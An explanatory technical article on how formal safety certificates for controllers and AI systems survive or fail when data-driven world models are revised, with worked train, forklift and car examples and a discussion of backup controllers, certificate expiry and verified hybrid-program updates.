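# Keeping safety certificates valid when a world model is revised by new data

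## What a safety certificate covers and how new data can undo it

A safety certificate is a checkable proof, or a sound mathematical bound, showing that a system's controller meets a safety requirement in a stated model of its surroundings. Engineers have produced such proofs for train control, and some AI researchers want advanced AI systems to carry them too. The model is usually based on data, and new data can change it. For example, a railway may retest its brakes and find them weaker than the old tests suggested, or a robot's learned simulator may be trained on another month of recordings. After such a change, whether the existing proof still supports any conclusion about safety depends on what changed in the model and what kind of claim the proof established.

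### The parts of a certificate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper arguing that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative guarantees, defines the parts in a general form. A *policy* P takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A *world model* M describes how the environment responds by returning, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Modellers often cannot tell which distribution is right, so they include every one they cannot exclude, and the proof has to work for all of them. The paper suggests this treatment for human behaviour in particular.

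A *safety specification* S assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. A *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or bounds that number. Its strongest possible result is a proof that the probability of failure in the model is zero, but a sound upper bound on that probability also counts as a certificate.

The certificate is therefore a claim about three things at once:

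> policy P, in world model M, satisfies specification S.

A *revision* is any change made to M because of new data, whether the system makes it automatically or its designers make it by hand. The old proof is still correct for M, but it establishes nothing about the revised model, M′. The certificate is *stale* until someone rechecks it or shows that no recheck is necessary.

Doubt about the model weakens a certificate even before any revision. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system behaves as proved. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps, so a certificate may give little assurance over long periods of operation even if nobody revises the model.

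Good performance after an update does not show that a system is still safe, according to *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Even as the system gets better at its task, a new dynamics model can invalidate the uncertainty margins on which a safety filter relies, and a sensor or software change can invalidate its timing bounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, likewise holds that earlier guarantees apply only under their original assumptions, and that each update requires identifying which checks to repeat. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for certificates that update online as the agent revises its model. These proposals are still mostly aspirations, and Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence of automatic re-certification for world models that keep learning.

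### Narrowing, widening and structural revisions

A *narrowing* revision only removes possibilities that the old model allowed. For example, the learning system in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models and acts safely with respect to all of them. During operation, it drops candidates that observations contradict and never adds new ones.

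A *widening* revision admits behaviour that the old model excluded. It is the natural correction for an overconfident model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) studies how prediction errors in a learned model can make a safety filter confident in regions that are unsafe. Repairing such an error means readmitting outcomes that the filter had ruled out. A revision can also be a widening without making any new events possible. Suppose a model puts the chance of a valve failure at exactly 1%, and new data move it to 2%. This is a widening because the old model did not allow the 2% distribution. A proof that harm is impossible would still hold after this revision, but a proof that harm has probability at most 1% might not.

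A *structural* revision changes the vocabulary of the model by adding variables or new kinds of object. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with obstacles that appear after deployment, which many existing proof methods cannot handle because they assume a fixed environment. A structural revision can invalidate the proof and also leave the specification S incomplete, because designers write S in the model's terms. For example, the rule "keep two metres from every listed obstacle" gives no protection against an unlisted one. Someone then has to restate S before the system can be checked against it.

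Some structural revisions can leave existing safety proofs valid. Suppose engineers add brake temperature to a model of a train. If the old model already allowed every braking rate that can occur at any temperature, then removing the temperature readings from any behaviour in the new model gives a behaviour that the old model allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues call a coarse model that is related to a detailed one in this way a *sound abstraction*. A proof about the coarse model then also holds for the detailed one, provided that the definition of harm does not mention temperature.

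### The inclusion rule

For a large class of specifications, a simple test shows whether a certificate survives. Let Beh(P, M) be the set of all finite histories that policy P can produce in model M, and let H be the set of histories in which harm has occurred. "Every behaviour avoids harm" means that Beh(P, M) and H have no history in common.

**Rule.** If every history in Beh(P, M′) also belongs to Beh(P, M), and P avoids harm in M, then P avoids harm in M′.

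**Proof.** Take any history h that P can produce in M′. By assumption, P can also produce h in M. The certificate shows that no history P can produce in M belongs to H, so h does not belong to H. Since h was arbitrary, P avoids harm in M′.

No recheck is necessary, however long the original proof took to find. *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (van Glabbeek, 2010) proves the rule for labelled transition systems, which are abstract machines that move between states by performing named actions. It also proves a converse. If M′ admits even one history that M excluded, some property of this form holds in M and fails in M′. The property "nothing happens except what M allowed" is always an example. So no weaker condition could protect every such property.

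A given specification may still hold after a widening if none of the added histories violate it, but the old proof is no longer enough to show that it does.

The rule also applies to probabilities. If, for every state and action, M′ allows only distributions that M already allowed, then the worst-case probability of harm in M′ cannot exceed the worst case in M, because it is a maximum over a subset of the same choices. A proof that the probability of harm is at most 1% in M therefore still holds in M′, as does a proof that harm is impossible.

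The rule applies only when P stays fixed. Wang and colleagues distinguish policies that learned from a model's imagined trajectories, and may not consult it in operation, from planners that query the model while choosing actions. Revising M therefore also changes a planner's policy, from P to some P′. The new policy may do things the old one never did, so Beh(P′, M′) can contain histories absent from Beh(P, M) even though the model only narrowed.

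### Claims that the rule does not protect

A revision that removes possible behaviors from the model can also remove desirable ones. Fulton and Platzer's logic has separate operators for claims about all behaviors and claims about some behavior. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds in every state the system α can reach, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after some run of α. The inclusion rule protects claims of the first kind. A claim of the second kind, such as that a drone can still reach a landing site, may fail after a narrowing revision because the data may have ruled out the only route.

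A system can avoid harm by doing nothing. For example, a train that never leaves the depot passes every test of the form "no collision occurs". *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* (2011) points out that a system in which no operation is ever possible counts as a valid refinement when the only test is inclusion of behaviours.

A revised model can pass the inclusion test and still violate a *liveness* property, a claim that something good will eventually happen. Suppose the old model allows one complete run, "depart, arrive", but in the revised model the train departs and then stops forever. Every finite history of the revised model was already a history of the old one, so the test succeeds even though the train no longer arrives. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) therefore requires a stronger condition for such properties, inclusion of the *live*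 traces, which come from runs that meet the system's liveness requirements.

Removing behaviours from a model can also invalidate a secrecy claim. Under one definition, called possibilistic noninterference, a system keeps a secret if each public output is compatible with several values of the secret. Removing enough behaviours can leave an output compatible with only one value, which reveals the secret. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) uses this property to show that a claim proved for one set of behaviours does not always hold for a subset of them. The claims that always carry over are exactly the *subset-closed* ones, which *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) defines as properties that hold for every subset of any set that has them. Claims that every behaviour avoids harm are subset-closed, but the secrecy claim is not.

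This matters for AI because Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly than formal verification does. Their specifications may include counterfactual claims and properties of whole sets of behaviours, such as secrecy. A designer has to check the form of the specification before relying on the inclusion rule.

### A train with fifty metres to spare

In modern train control, a control centre radios each train a point that it must not pass. The train must always have enough room to stop before that point by emergency braking. *Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System* (2011) calls this room the safe braking distance. A train at speed v with braking rate b needs v²/(2b) metres on level track, ignoring the delay before the brakes take hold.

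A train travelling at 20 m/s is 450 m from its stopping point and has a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 m/s², so it needs 400 m to stop. Its policy P is to hold its speed until 400 m remain and then brake fully. The specification S is that it never passes the stopping point. The model M allows any braking rate of 0.5 m/s² or more, since "guaranteed" means a lower limit. Real systems also rely on such a limit. CLEARSY's *System Level Formal Verification*, slides from a company that verified train control for the Flushing line, takes as known a minimum braking rate under the worst brake failures and the worst wheel slip. According to the slides, gradients can double the stopping distance, so a corrected track map could matter as much as a brake test.

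If new tests raise the guaranteed rate to 0.6, the revision is a narrowing because it removes every behaviour with a rate between 0.5 and 0.6. The certificate remains valid by the inclusion rule, with no need to calculate the new stopping distance, which is at most 333 m. But if the onboard computer uses the higher rate to delay braking until 333 m remain, that is a new policy whose safety depends on the new rate. If later data put the rate back at 0.5, a train following that policy would have 67 m too little track to guarantee stopping in time.

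If the tests instead lower the rate to 0.4, the change is a widening, and the train now needs 500 m to stop. The certificate is no longer valid, and the obvious fallback of braking immediately also fails, because with only 450 m left the train may pass the stopping point at about 6 m/s. If the same figure had arrived 2.5 seconds earlier, when the train was 50 m further back, immediate braking would have been just enough.

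In a range between these cases, the certificate fails but the fallback still works. If the braking rate is between about 0.444 and 0.5, waiting until 400 m remain is no longer provably safe, but braking at once from 450 m is. A more cautious policy that began braking with 430 m left would have kept its certificate down to about 0.465. This margin sacrifices some speed but lets the certificate survive a larger downward revision of the rate. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) proves that its constraints on such parameters are sharp, meaning that they mark the exact boundary of safety. A designer can use such a proof to work out how much margin a policy has, though a policy that runs right at the boundary has none left for a revision.

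The fallback failed here because its safety depended on the same braking rate as the policy's. Wang and colleagues argue that safety layers in general should draw on partly independent evidence, since one shared error can otherwise make them all fail.

### Three questions for every case

A certificate remains valid after a revision that narrows the model, provided the specification has the right form and the policy stays fixed. A certificate can also be written from the start to cover a *model family*, which is a set of models or a range of parameter values. It then remains valid after any revision that stays inside the family, including some that would have widened a single model.

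Rechecking the train's certificate takes one division. For a large learned model, a recheck may mean repeating the whole proof, unless *incremental re-verification* can redo only the work that the revision affects, or *proof reuse* can carry over parts of the old proof or of the search that found it.

Until the recheck is finished, a *runtime monitor* can check whether observations still agree with the model, and a *shield* can replace any action that it cannot show to be safe. A *fallback controller*, simpler than the main policy, can take over and bring the system to a safe state. Switching the system off is not always safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in traffic. Each of these measures must be justified separately under the revised model, and must act while the system is still in the *safe set*, the states from which some controller can keep it safe.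 At the revised rate of 0.4, the train had left the safe set 50 m before the new figure arrived.

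## Backup controllers and expiring certificates in the guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues devote most of their framework to producing a certificate before deployment. Their discussion section also covers what should happen after deployment, when observations may show that the world model was wrong. They propose a runtime monitor to look for signs of this and a backup system to take over if the monitor finds any. They also propose a time limit on the certificate. When the certificate expires, the AI system must pass verification again. Otherwise, it must shut down or move to a safe mode.

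### Handing over to a backup

The proposal advises designers to expect errors in the world model and to assume that conditions will drift away from those in the data, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. For example, people may start driving more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so a good record over the first million miles may be a poor guide to the next million. Some of the learning methods considered in the proposal also keep training the world model during operation, so a certificate for such a model may need attention even if the surroundings never change.

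Disabling the AI system is the simplest response to an inaccurate world model, but it is not always safe, so the guaranteed safe AI proposal also includes a trustworthy backup. In its example of an autonomous car, the main controller follows a "rulebook", a ranked set of driving rules, in specified scenarios. The world model for these scenarios covers the weather, the space around the car, the car's other components and the behaviour of other road users. Outside these scenarios, the car only has to satisfy a smaller core specification, which the backup is responsible for meeting. The backup has its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors check whether the main model's assumptions still hold, and they should trigger the backup before the car leaves the conditions those assumptions describe.

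The backup's weaker assumptions matter because of the inclusion rule. Suppose the main model allows other cars to brake at up to 6 m/s², and the backup's model allows up to 9. New data then show a car braking at 8. The main controller's certificate is now stale, but the backup's remains valid without a recheck because its model already allowed this behaviour. The backup can therefore drive the car while engineers reverify the main controller. Because the backup has to guard against more possibilities, it can guarantee less. It might guarantee a safe stop at the roadside but not arrival at the destination.

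### When a certificate should expire

A time limit offers some protection against errors that the monitor has not found. The limit can be chosen using the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from the previous section, where ε is the maximum chance that the model is wrong at any one step. If ε is 0.0001, the bound is 0.990 for 100 steps and 0.905 for 1,000.

To find the expiry date, a designer chooses the lowest acceptable confidence c and solves for n:

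> n ≤ ln c / ln(1 − ε), which is roughly (1 − c)/ε when c is close to 1.

If ε is 0.0001, a certificate that must justify 99% confidence lasts for 100 steps, and one that must justify 90% lasts for 1,053. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. For that controller's certificate to last a day at 99%, ε would have to be about one in 86 million. These figures apply when the proof shows that harm is impossible in the model. If the proof shows only that harm has probability at most p, the justified confidence falls by up to p.

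Renewing the certificate reduces the risk only if someone uses the new observations to correct the model or re-estimate ε. Otherwise, ten consecutive 100-step certificates, each justifying 99.0% confidence, together justify 90.5% confidence over 1,000 steps, which is no better than one certificate covering all 1,000.

The formula suits new errors that can arise at each step, such as a pedestrian doing something the model rules out. A mistaken constant, such as an overestimate of the road's grip, is wrong from the first step. If there is a 5% chance of such a mistake, the proof justifies at most 95% confidence, however short the horizon.

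The bound takes ε as given, so a designer needs evidence for its value, such as the operating record. About 30,000 steps without a mismatch between model and observation support a value of 0.0001 at the 95% confidence level, provided that future conditions resemble past ones. A single mismatch in that record raises the supported value to about 0.00016 and cuts the 99% lifetime from 100 steps to 63. New data can therefore bring the expiry date forward even if the model's predictions stay the same.

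Verification also has to finish before the current certificate expires. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the framework, notes that a shorter horizon makes each proof easier but means the next proof is due sooner. Suppose verification takes a minute and the verifier handles one certificate at a time. At ten steps a second, each certificate has to last at least 600 steps, or the system will spend some time in safe mode. With ε at 0.0001, confidence over 600 steps is only 94%. Designers who insist on 99% need either a verifier that finishes within ten seconds or a more accurate model. A verifier that starts before the old certificate expires also has to leave out the most recent observations.

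### Switching while recovery is still possible

Andrew Dickson argues that guarantees about AI systems in the physical world may be possible only over short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that short guarantees can be enough if the system has a good backup. Its example is black-box Simplex, a version of an older switching design from control engineering. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally runs the system, and a more conservative baseline controller is the backup. A state is *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. The verifier only has to show that the system will remain recoverable for the next two steps, not that the advanced controller is safe.

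Suppose the verifier has established that the system will be in a recoverable state at the next step. It then checks whether the advanced controller would also leave the system recoverable at the step after that. If so, the advanced controller continues, and the system is again known to be recoverable one step ahead. If not, or if the verifier cannot determine this, the baseline controller takes over at the next step, while recovery is still possible.

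With this design, engineers can retrain or replace the advanced controller without a new proof, because the argument holds for any controller, including a planner whose policy changes whenever the model does. Revising the model still requires a recheck, because the verifier uses the model to predict the next two steps and to decide which states are recoverable.

A switch also takes time, and the surroundings keep moving meanwhile. Let t_d be the time from the first sign of danger to the alarm, t_s the time from the alarm until the backup has control, and t_r the time the backup then needs to reach a safe state. Let T be the time from the first sign of danger until harm occurs if nobody intervenes. The backup succeeds only if

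> t_d + t_s + t_r < T.

Put another way, the system leaves the recoverable states at time T − t_r, and detection and switching must finish before then.

For example, suppose a robot takes 4 seconds to cross a warehouse aisle. Forklifts come round a corner 15 m away, and in the model their speed is at most 3 m/s, so none can arrive in less than 5 seconds. The certificate shows that the robot may start to cross whenever the aisle is clear. The backup controller moves the robot out of the aisle by the nearer side, which takes at most 2 seconds. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect that a forklift is exceeding the modelled speed, and switching to the backup takes 0.3 seconds, so the whole manoeuvre takes up to 2.8 seconds.

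Now suppose that forklifts can reach 4.5 m/s, which leaves 3.3 seconds. That is too short for a full crossing, so the main certificate fails, but the backup still has enough time if detection and switching take less than 1.3 seconds. Under the old model, which allows 5 seconds, they could take up to 3. A monitor that needed 1.5 seconds would therefore pass a check against the old model but be too slow at the revised speed. Designers have to check the timing condition against the largest revision that the backup should handle, rather than the current model.

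Wang and colleagues recommend a standard way to measure these delays. Detection time runs from when an outside observer would say the hazard began to the first alert the system can act on. Intervention time runs from that alert until the backup takes effect. Recovery time starts when the system enters an unsafe or degraded mode, so it can overlap with the other two, and adding all three may count part of the delay twice. They also warn that two detectors with similar average scores can differ greatly in safety value if one raises its alarm too late for intervention to help. Even a quick switch to the backup can fail if the backup starts from a different internal state than the verifier assumed.

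How quickly a monitor detects an error in the world model depends on the kind of error. A single forklift moving at 4.5 m/s contradicts a model that limits forklifts to 3 m/s. A wrong probability takes much longer to detect. A monitor needs about 1,500 trials to tell a valve that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. If harm can occur within the first few hundred trials, the monitor will probably not detect the error in time.

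A monitor also needs explicit assumptions to check. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned world models often leave their operating assumptions and uncertainty limits outside the model. Zou argues that an autonomous vehicle has to detect a change such as worsening visibility and also work out what it implies for safe operation. The size of a prediction error is not enough for that because, according to Wang and colleagues, the same error can come from a wrong model, a changed environment, a faulty sensor or an attack.

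### When the same revision defeats the backup

If the forklifts can reach 6 m/s, the robot has only 2.5 seconds, and the backup fails too. The backup can tolerate speeds up to about 5.4 m/s, which is higher than the main controller's limit. As with the train in the previous section, both controllers depend on the same quantity, here the forklifts' top speed. The designers could have prepared for this revision by adding a mirror that let the robot see forklifts from 17 m away, which would give it just over 2.8 seconds at 6 m/s, enough for the backup to work. A gate that kept forklifts out during a crossing would make their speed irrelevant, though the backup would then depend on the gate.

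Shared assumptions can greatly reduce the value of a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail in at most one case in n, and do so independently, both fail in at most one case in n². If n is 1,000, that is one case in a million. But suppose the main controller fails in one case in 1,000, and a tenth of those failures come from a false assumption that also makes the backup fail. Both then fail in at least one case in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Besides numbers in the model, the shared element can be a camera feed, a map or an internal state estimate, as Wang and colleagues mention.

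Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several levels of backup. Designers could give each level weaker assumptions than the one above it, and the last might assume little beyond established physics, which new data are unlikely to overturn in everyday conditions. However, the authors point out that physics alone does not settle many safety questions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data. A proof about braking likewise needs the friction of a particular road, which rain can change within minutes. The authors suggest that AI could help produce bug-free software and tamper-proof hardware for backups, but these would not correct a wrong friction value.

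Dickson objects that the framework's proofs will only ever be about simplified and uncertain representations of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For instance, a model can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. A proof based on that bound still holds after many revisions, such as when new data move the expected value from 35 to 42 degrees. A reading of 52 would invalidate the proof, and for that case the essay relies on the monitor and a more conservative policy.

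The essay's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulator, which represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation is good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified error bound. The essay suggests that a monitor could detect when real data deviate from the approximation and switch to a backup. Without an error bound, though, designers have no proven way to decide how large a deviation is dangerous and therefore when to switch.

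The computer scientist Tom Dietterich makes a more general objection: safety in an open world cannot be proved because nobody can perfectly quantify what a model leaves out. The essay's partial answer is that designers do not need a complete definition of safety, since in black-box Simplex they only have to verify that the system stays recoverable. This simplifies the specification, but the objection still applies because recoverability is also a claim about a model. According to the essay, the approach is best suited to areas with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. In areas like electrical grids, designers have a better chance of choosing assumptions for the backup that later data will not contradict.

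### Renewing certificates automatically

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes renewing certificates as part of learning. A verifier would track how well the current model supports the specification. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a policy update, direct the agent to collect more data, or refine the model.

Under this proposal, a certificate could fail in one region and remain valid in others. In the paper's example, a delivery robot has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data did not include the forklifts that use it. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot could keep using the corridor. Local estimates of the model's error would also determine how far ahead the agent may plan. In the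 expiry formula, each region would have its own ε and therefore its own horizon.

One basis for the proposal is *safe policy improvement*, a method that maintains a set of models that are consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under all of them. The method guarantees only improvement over the old policy, so it does not establish that either policy is safe. Existing versions also need a lot of data and do not scale to general state spaces.

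The proposal also covers structural changes. If something blocks a corridor, for example, a large language model rewrites the specification and the world model, and the verifier checks the result. But proving that the robot satisfies the rewritten specification does not prove that it satisfies the original, so someone has to check that the language model has not dropped a safety requirement. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. It acknowledges that frequent revisions can make verification a bottleneck and that drift in the specification can amplify errors.

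*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes a way to automate the decision to deploy an updated system. Each safety claim about a dataset, model or tool includes a cryptographic hash of that item, so evidence for an old version no longer matches once the item changes. The claims form a graph of dependencies. After a change, the system rechecks only the claims that depend on the changed item and reuses cached results for the rest. An automated policy then permits or blocks deployment. Zhao estimates that checking the whole graph takes seconds for a typical large project. That estimate excludes the time needed to produce new evidence, which for a world model could mean a new proof.

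Zhao gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. When engineers add 2,000 documents rated 80% accurate to 8,000 rated 95%, the system calculates a new accuracy of 92% as a weighted average, without a new test. This average is not a safety bound, because if users ask mainly about the new documents, the accuracy of the material they rely on may be closer to 80%.

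Some weeks after deployment, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, passing both the 3% limit for an alert and the 4% limit for an automatic return to the previous version. Zhao says the likely cause is that users have moved to topics that the documents cover poorly. But they will ask the previous version about the same topics, so it may do no better. The change that invalidated the evidence for the current version may also have invalidated the evidence for its backup.

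Wang and colleagues recommend counting a return to an earlier version as successful only if it restores the whole earlier combination of components, passes a predefined test and finishes before a deadline. For a new version, they recommend setting the acceptance thresholds first and then comparing it with the old version on a fixed set of scenarios and on newly discovered hazards. The new version should also run alongside the old one, without controlling the system, before it receives full authority. Recertification should cover every claim and assumption that the update affects.

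Wang and colleagues recommend these steps but do not claim that anyone has validated them across the field. Evidence for automatic recertification is sparse (see the previous section), and most of the operational studies Wang and colleagues examined test a single detector, controller switch or release, not a series of updates.

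## Updating a model together with its proof: verified hybrid programs

Fulton and Platzer's learning system, introduced in the first section, already does part of what these proposals describe. When designers change the model, the system rewrites the controller and the safety proof to match. Fulton and Platzer call such a change a *verification-preserving model update*. Designers mostly apply these updates before deployment to build a set of candidate models, each with its own proof, which the system narrows down during operation.

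### Hybrid programs and proof scripts

A *hybrid program* combines control code with differential equations. It usually repeats a loop in which the controller picks an action and the physics then runs for a short time. The safety claim has the form

> init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here *ctrl* stands for the control code, *plant* for the differential equations, and the star for any number of repetitions. The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying *init*, every state it can reach is safe.

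*Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), an overview of the approach, gives the example of a car at position p driving at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at o. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. If we ignore disturbances for now, the equations are p′ = v and v′ = a, where a is the chosen acceleration. The safety condition is p < o.

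The proof rests on a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that the car has room to brake:

> o − p > v²/(2B)

Braking preserves this condition, but acceleration might not, so the controller may accelerate only if the condition would still hold after T more seconds of acceleration.

No algorithm can prove every claim of this kind, so engineers build the proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, partly by hand and partly with its automatic search. They save each proof as a script of commands. Fulton and Platzer's script for a similar car model has just three steps. It moves the initial condition into the assumptions, supplies the invariant, and leaves the remaining goals to the automatic search.

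A verification-preserving model update takes a formula φ and a script that proves it, and returns a new formula ψ and a script that proves ψ. The definition alone does not require ψ to express the same safety property as φ, so an update could replace "the car stays short of the obstacle" with a trivially true statement and still satisfy it. Fulton and Platzer intend updates to preserve the original safety properties, but whoever writes an update must ensure that it does.

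### Changing numbers, adding disturbances and moving obstacles

The simplest update replaces a symbol with a measured value. The car's proof works for any positive A and B. If tests show that the brakes deliver 6 m/s², the update replaces B with 6 throughout the model, the controller's conditions and the script. If later tests give 5 m/s², engineers can substitute 5 for B in the original proof without looking for a new invariant. An automatic version of this update identifies the parameters and uses the initial conditions to limit their values, so that nobody can substitute, for example, a negative braking rate.

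A second update adds a disturbance, such as wind or an inaccurate actuator. The equation v′ = a becomes v′ = a + d, where d can take any value between two limits. This is a widening revision, so the update changes the controller's conditions to allow for the worst disturbance. If d is at most d_max, the car may speed up at A + d_max and slow down at only B − d_max. The invariant in the proof becomes o − p > v²/(2(B − d_max)), and the initial conditions require d_max to be less than B.

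For a car travelling at 20 m/s with A = 2, B = 6 and T = 0.5, the old controller may accelerate if the obstacle is more than 47.0 m away. With disturbances of up to 1 m/s², this threshold rises to 56.6 m, and the minimum distance for safe braking rises from 33.3 m to 40 m. The new proof therefore does not cover a car that is 35 m from the obstacle when the revision arrives, because the car does not satisfy the new initial condition. The new certificate is valid for the revised model, but engineers still have to check that it covers the system's current state.

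The third update makes a static obstacle move. In one version, an obstacle at the point (x, y) begins to circle the origin, following equations such as x′ = −y and y′ = x. The new controller keeps the robot away from the whole circle, not just the obstacle's original position. The new script first proves facts about circular motion, such as that x² + y² stays constant, and uses them in the rest of the proof. Suppose the obstacle starts at (3, 0), the robot is at (0, 4), and the controller requires a separation of 2 m. The robot is 5 m from the obstacle but only 1 m from the circle, so the new controller forbids a position that the old one allowed.

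The library also includes an update that needs no initial model. It takes data from earlier runs and a safety requirement, and produces differential equations, a controller, initial conditions and a proof. It works only for a subset of linear systems, those whose equations have sufficiently simple solutions. The proof shows that the controller is safe if the learned equations are right, but the equations are only known to fit the data collected so far.

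Updates can also run during operation, but Fulton and Platzer say it is easiest to apply them at design time because computing a new model and proof takes considerable work. Designers therefore have to anticipate how the model might be wrong. If they allow for three kinds of obstacle motion and five sizes of disturbance, they have up to 15 models to verify.

### Eliminating models during operation

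The runtime algorithm uses two checks for each model. A tool called ModelPlex derives them from the model and produces a proof that they are correct. The *controller monitor* checks whether the model's controller could take a proposed action. The *model monitor* checks whether the change from one observed state to the next is possible under the model. For the car, it compares the new position and speed with the solutions of the differential equations and checks that the obstacle has not moved. Both checks are ordinary arithmetic, so the system does not have to prove anything while it runs.

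The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a finite set of models, each with a safety proof and both monitors.
2. After each action, delete every model whose model monitor rejects the observed result.
3. Find the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models permit.
4. Let the learning algorithm choose one of these actions.
5. Carry out the action, observe the new state and the reward, update the learning algorithm, and return to step 2.

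For example, suppose designers do not know whether the car's brakes deliver 4, 5 or 6 m/s² and prepare a model for each value. At 20 m/s, the car must initially stay at least 50 m from the obstacle, which is the braking distance at 4 m/s². After half a second of braking, the three models predict speeds of 18, 17.5 and 17 m/s. If the car is travelling at 17.5 m/s, the system deletes the other two models. The car now needs about 31 m to stop, instead of the 38 m it would need at 4 m/s².

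Deleting wrong models gives the system more freedom, so Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that favours actions likely to rule models out. If, for every wrong model, there is always a safe action that distinguishes it from the accurate one, this version eventually eliminates all the wrong models with probability 1. Without that condition, choosing an informative action at each step may not be enough. In their counterexample, the system can set a quantity x to 0 or 1 only at the start, after which x grows at a rate of 0, 5 or x, depending on the model. Starting at 1 would distinguish all three models, but starting at 0 eliminates only the second, because the first and third both predict that x will stay at 0 forever.

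### Why the method is safe when one model is accurate

The safety theorem states that if the initial set contains an accurate model, every state the system visits is safe. A model is *accurate* if it has a safety proof and the real environment always responds to the actions the model permits in a way that its equations allow. The model does not have to predict exactly what will happen. It can allow a range of disturbances, for instance, as long as the real disturbance always falls within that range.

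The proof is by induction. Suppose the current state is safe and the accurate model m* is still in the set. The system takes an action that every remaining model permits, so m* permits it too. The environment then responds as m* allows, so the new state is safe because the safety proof for m* covers every state that m* can reach. The observed change also agrees with m*, so m* stays in the set and the same argument applies to the next step. At the first step, the system must satisfy the initial condition of m*.

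Deleting a model is a narrowing revision, but it also changes what the policy may do, so the inclusion rule does not cover it. The theorem still holds because the proof for m* covers every policy that takes only actions m* permits, so the learning algorithm can change its policy at every step without a recheck.

Keeping m* in the set requires a model monitor with no false alarms. ModelPlex guarantees that its monitor accepts only changes that the model allows, but *Safe AI for CPS* notes that some monitors also reject some allowed changes. Such a false alarm, or one caused by a noisy speed reading, could permanently remove the accurate model from the set.

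The theorem also assumes that the remaining models always have at least one safe action in common. For example, one model may have an obstacle ahead, so the car must brake, while another has a truck with weak brakes close behind, so the car must not brake. If the car cannot steer around the obstacle, no action is safe in both models. The published algorithm then has no action to choose from, and designers have to specify what the car should do.

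### What happens when every model is deleted

If the real braking rate is 5.6 m/s², the car in the earlier example slows to 17.2 m/s after half a second. None of the three models predicted this speed, so the system deletes all of them. Step 3 requires every remaining model to permit an action, and with no models left, every action meets that requirement. The learning algorithm is then allowed to accelerate toward the obstacle, even though the car brakes harder than in two of the three models.

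This behaviour is a consequence of the published listing, not something that Fulton and Platzer claim. It does not contradict their theorem, which assumes that an accurate model is in the set. But the theorem gives no protection when designers have left that model out, so an implementation should test for an empty set between steps 2 and 3 and then stop the system or switch to a fallback controller. (Parameter sets in adaptive control can become empty in the same way.)

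Designers can reduce the risk by using ranges instead of single values. A model that allows any braking rate of at least 4 m/s² would have been consistent with the observation. Fulton and Platzer mention that restricting parameters to a list of discrete values is one way to make the safety check computable, but such a list will usually omit the true value.

Adding one very broad model that no observation could contradict would also keep the set from becoming empty, but the system would then have to obey that model's restrictions permanently and would gain little or nothing when other models were deleted. A broad model is more useful as the basis for a separate fallback controller that takes over only when the set is empty.

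Even then, the fallback may start too late, as it did for the train in the first section. If the real braking rate is 3.5 m/s², a car that began braking from 20 m/s with 50 m left will hit the obstacle whatever the fallback does. The set is also empty in the harmless case where the rate is 5.6 m/s², so an empty set doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Fulton and Platzer's earlier method, *justified speculative control*, uses a single model and also lifts all restrictions on the learner when observations contradict that model, so that the system can try to recover. A refined version rewards the system for bringing its observations back into agreement with the model. In experiments, this quickly returned the system to states known to be safe, but the method does not guarantee recovery. The restrictions return as soon as the model fits again, whereas the newer algorithm permanently deletes models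 that observations contradict, so its learner stays unrestricted once no models remain.

### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer compared the two methods on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead. In their simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor changed at random between episodes but stayed constant within each one. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the new method never crashed, while justified speculative control crashed 204 times, or about once every five episodes. The new method also earned more reward.

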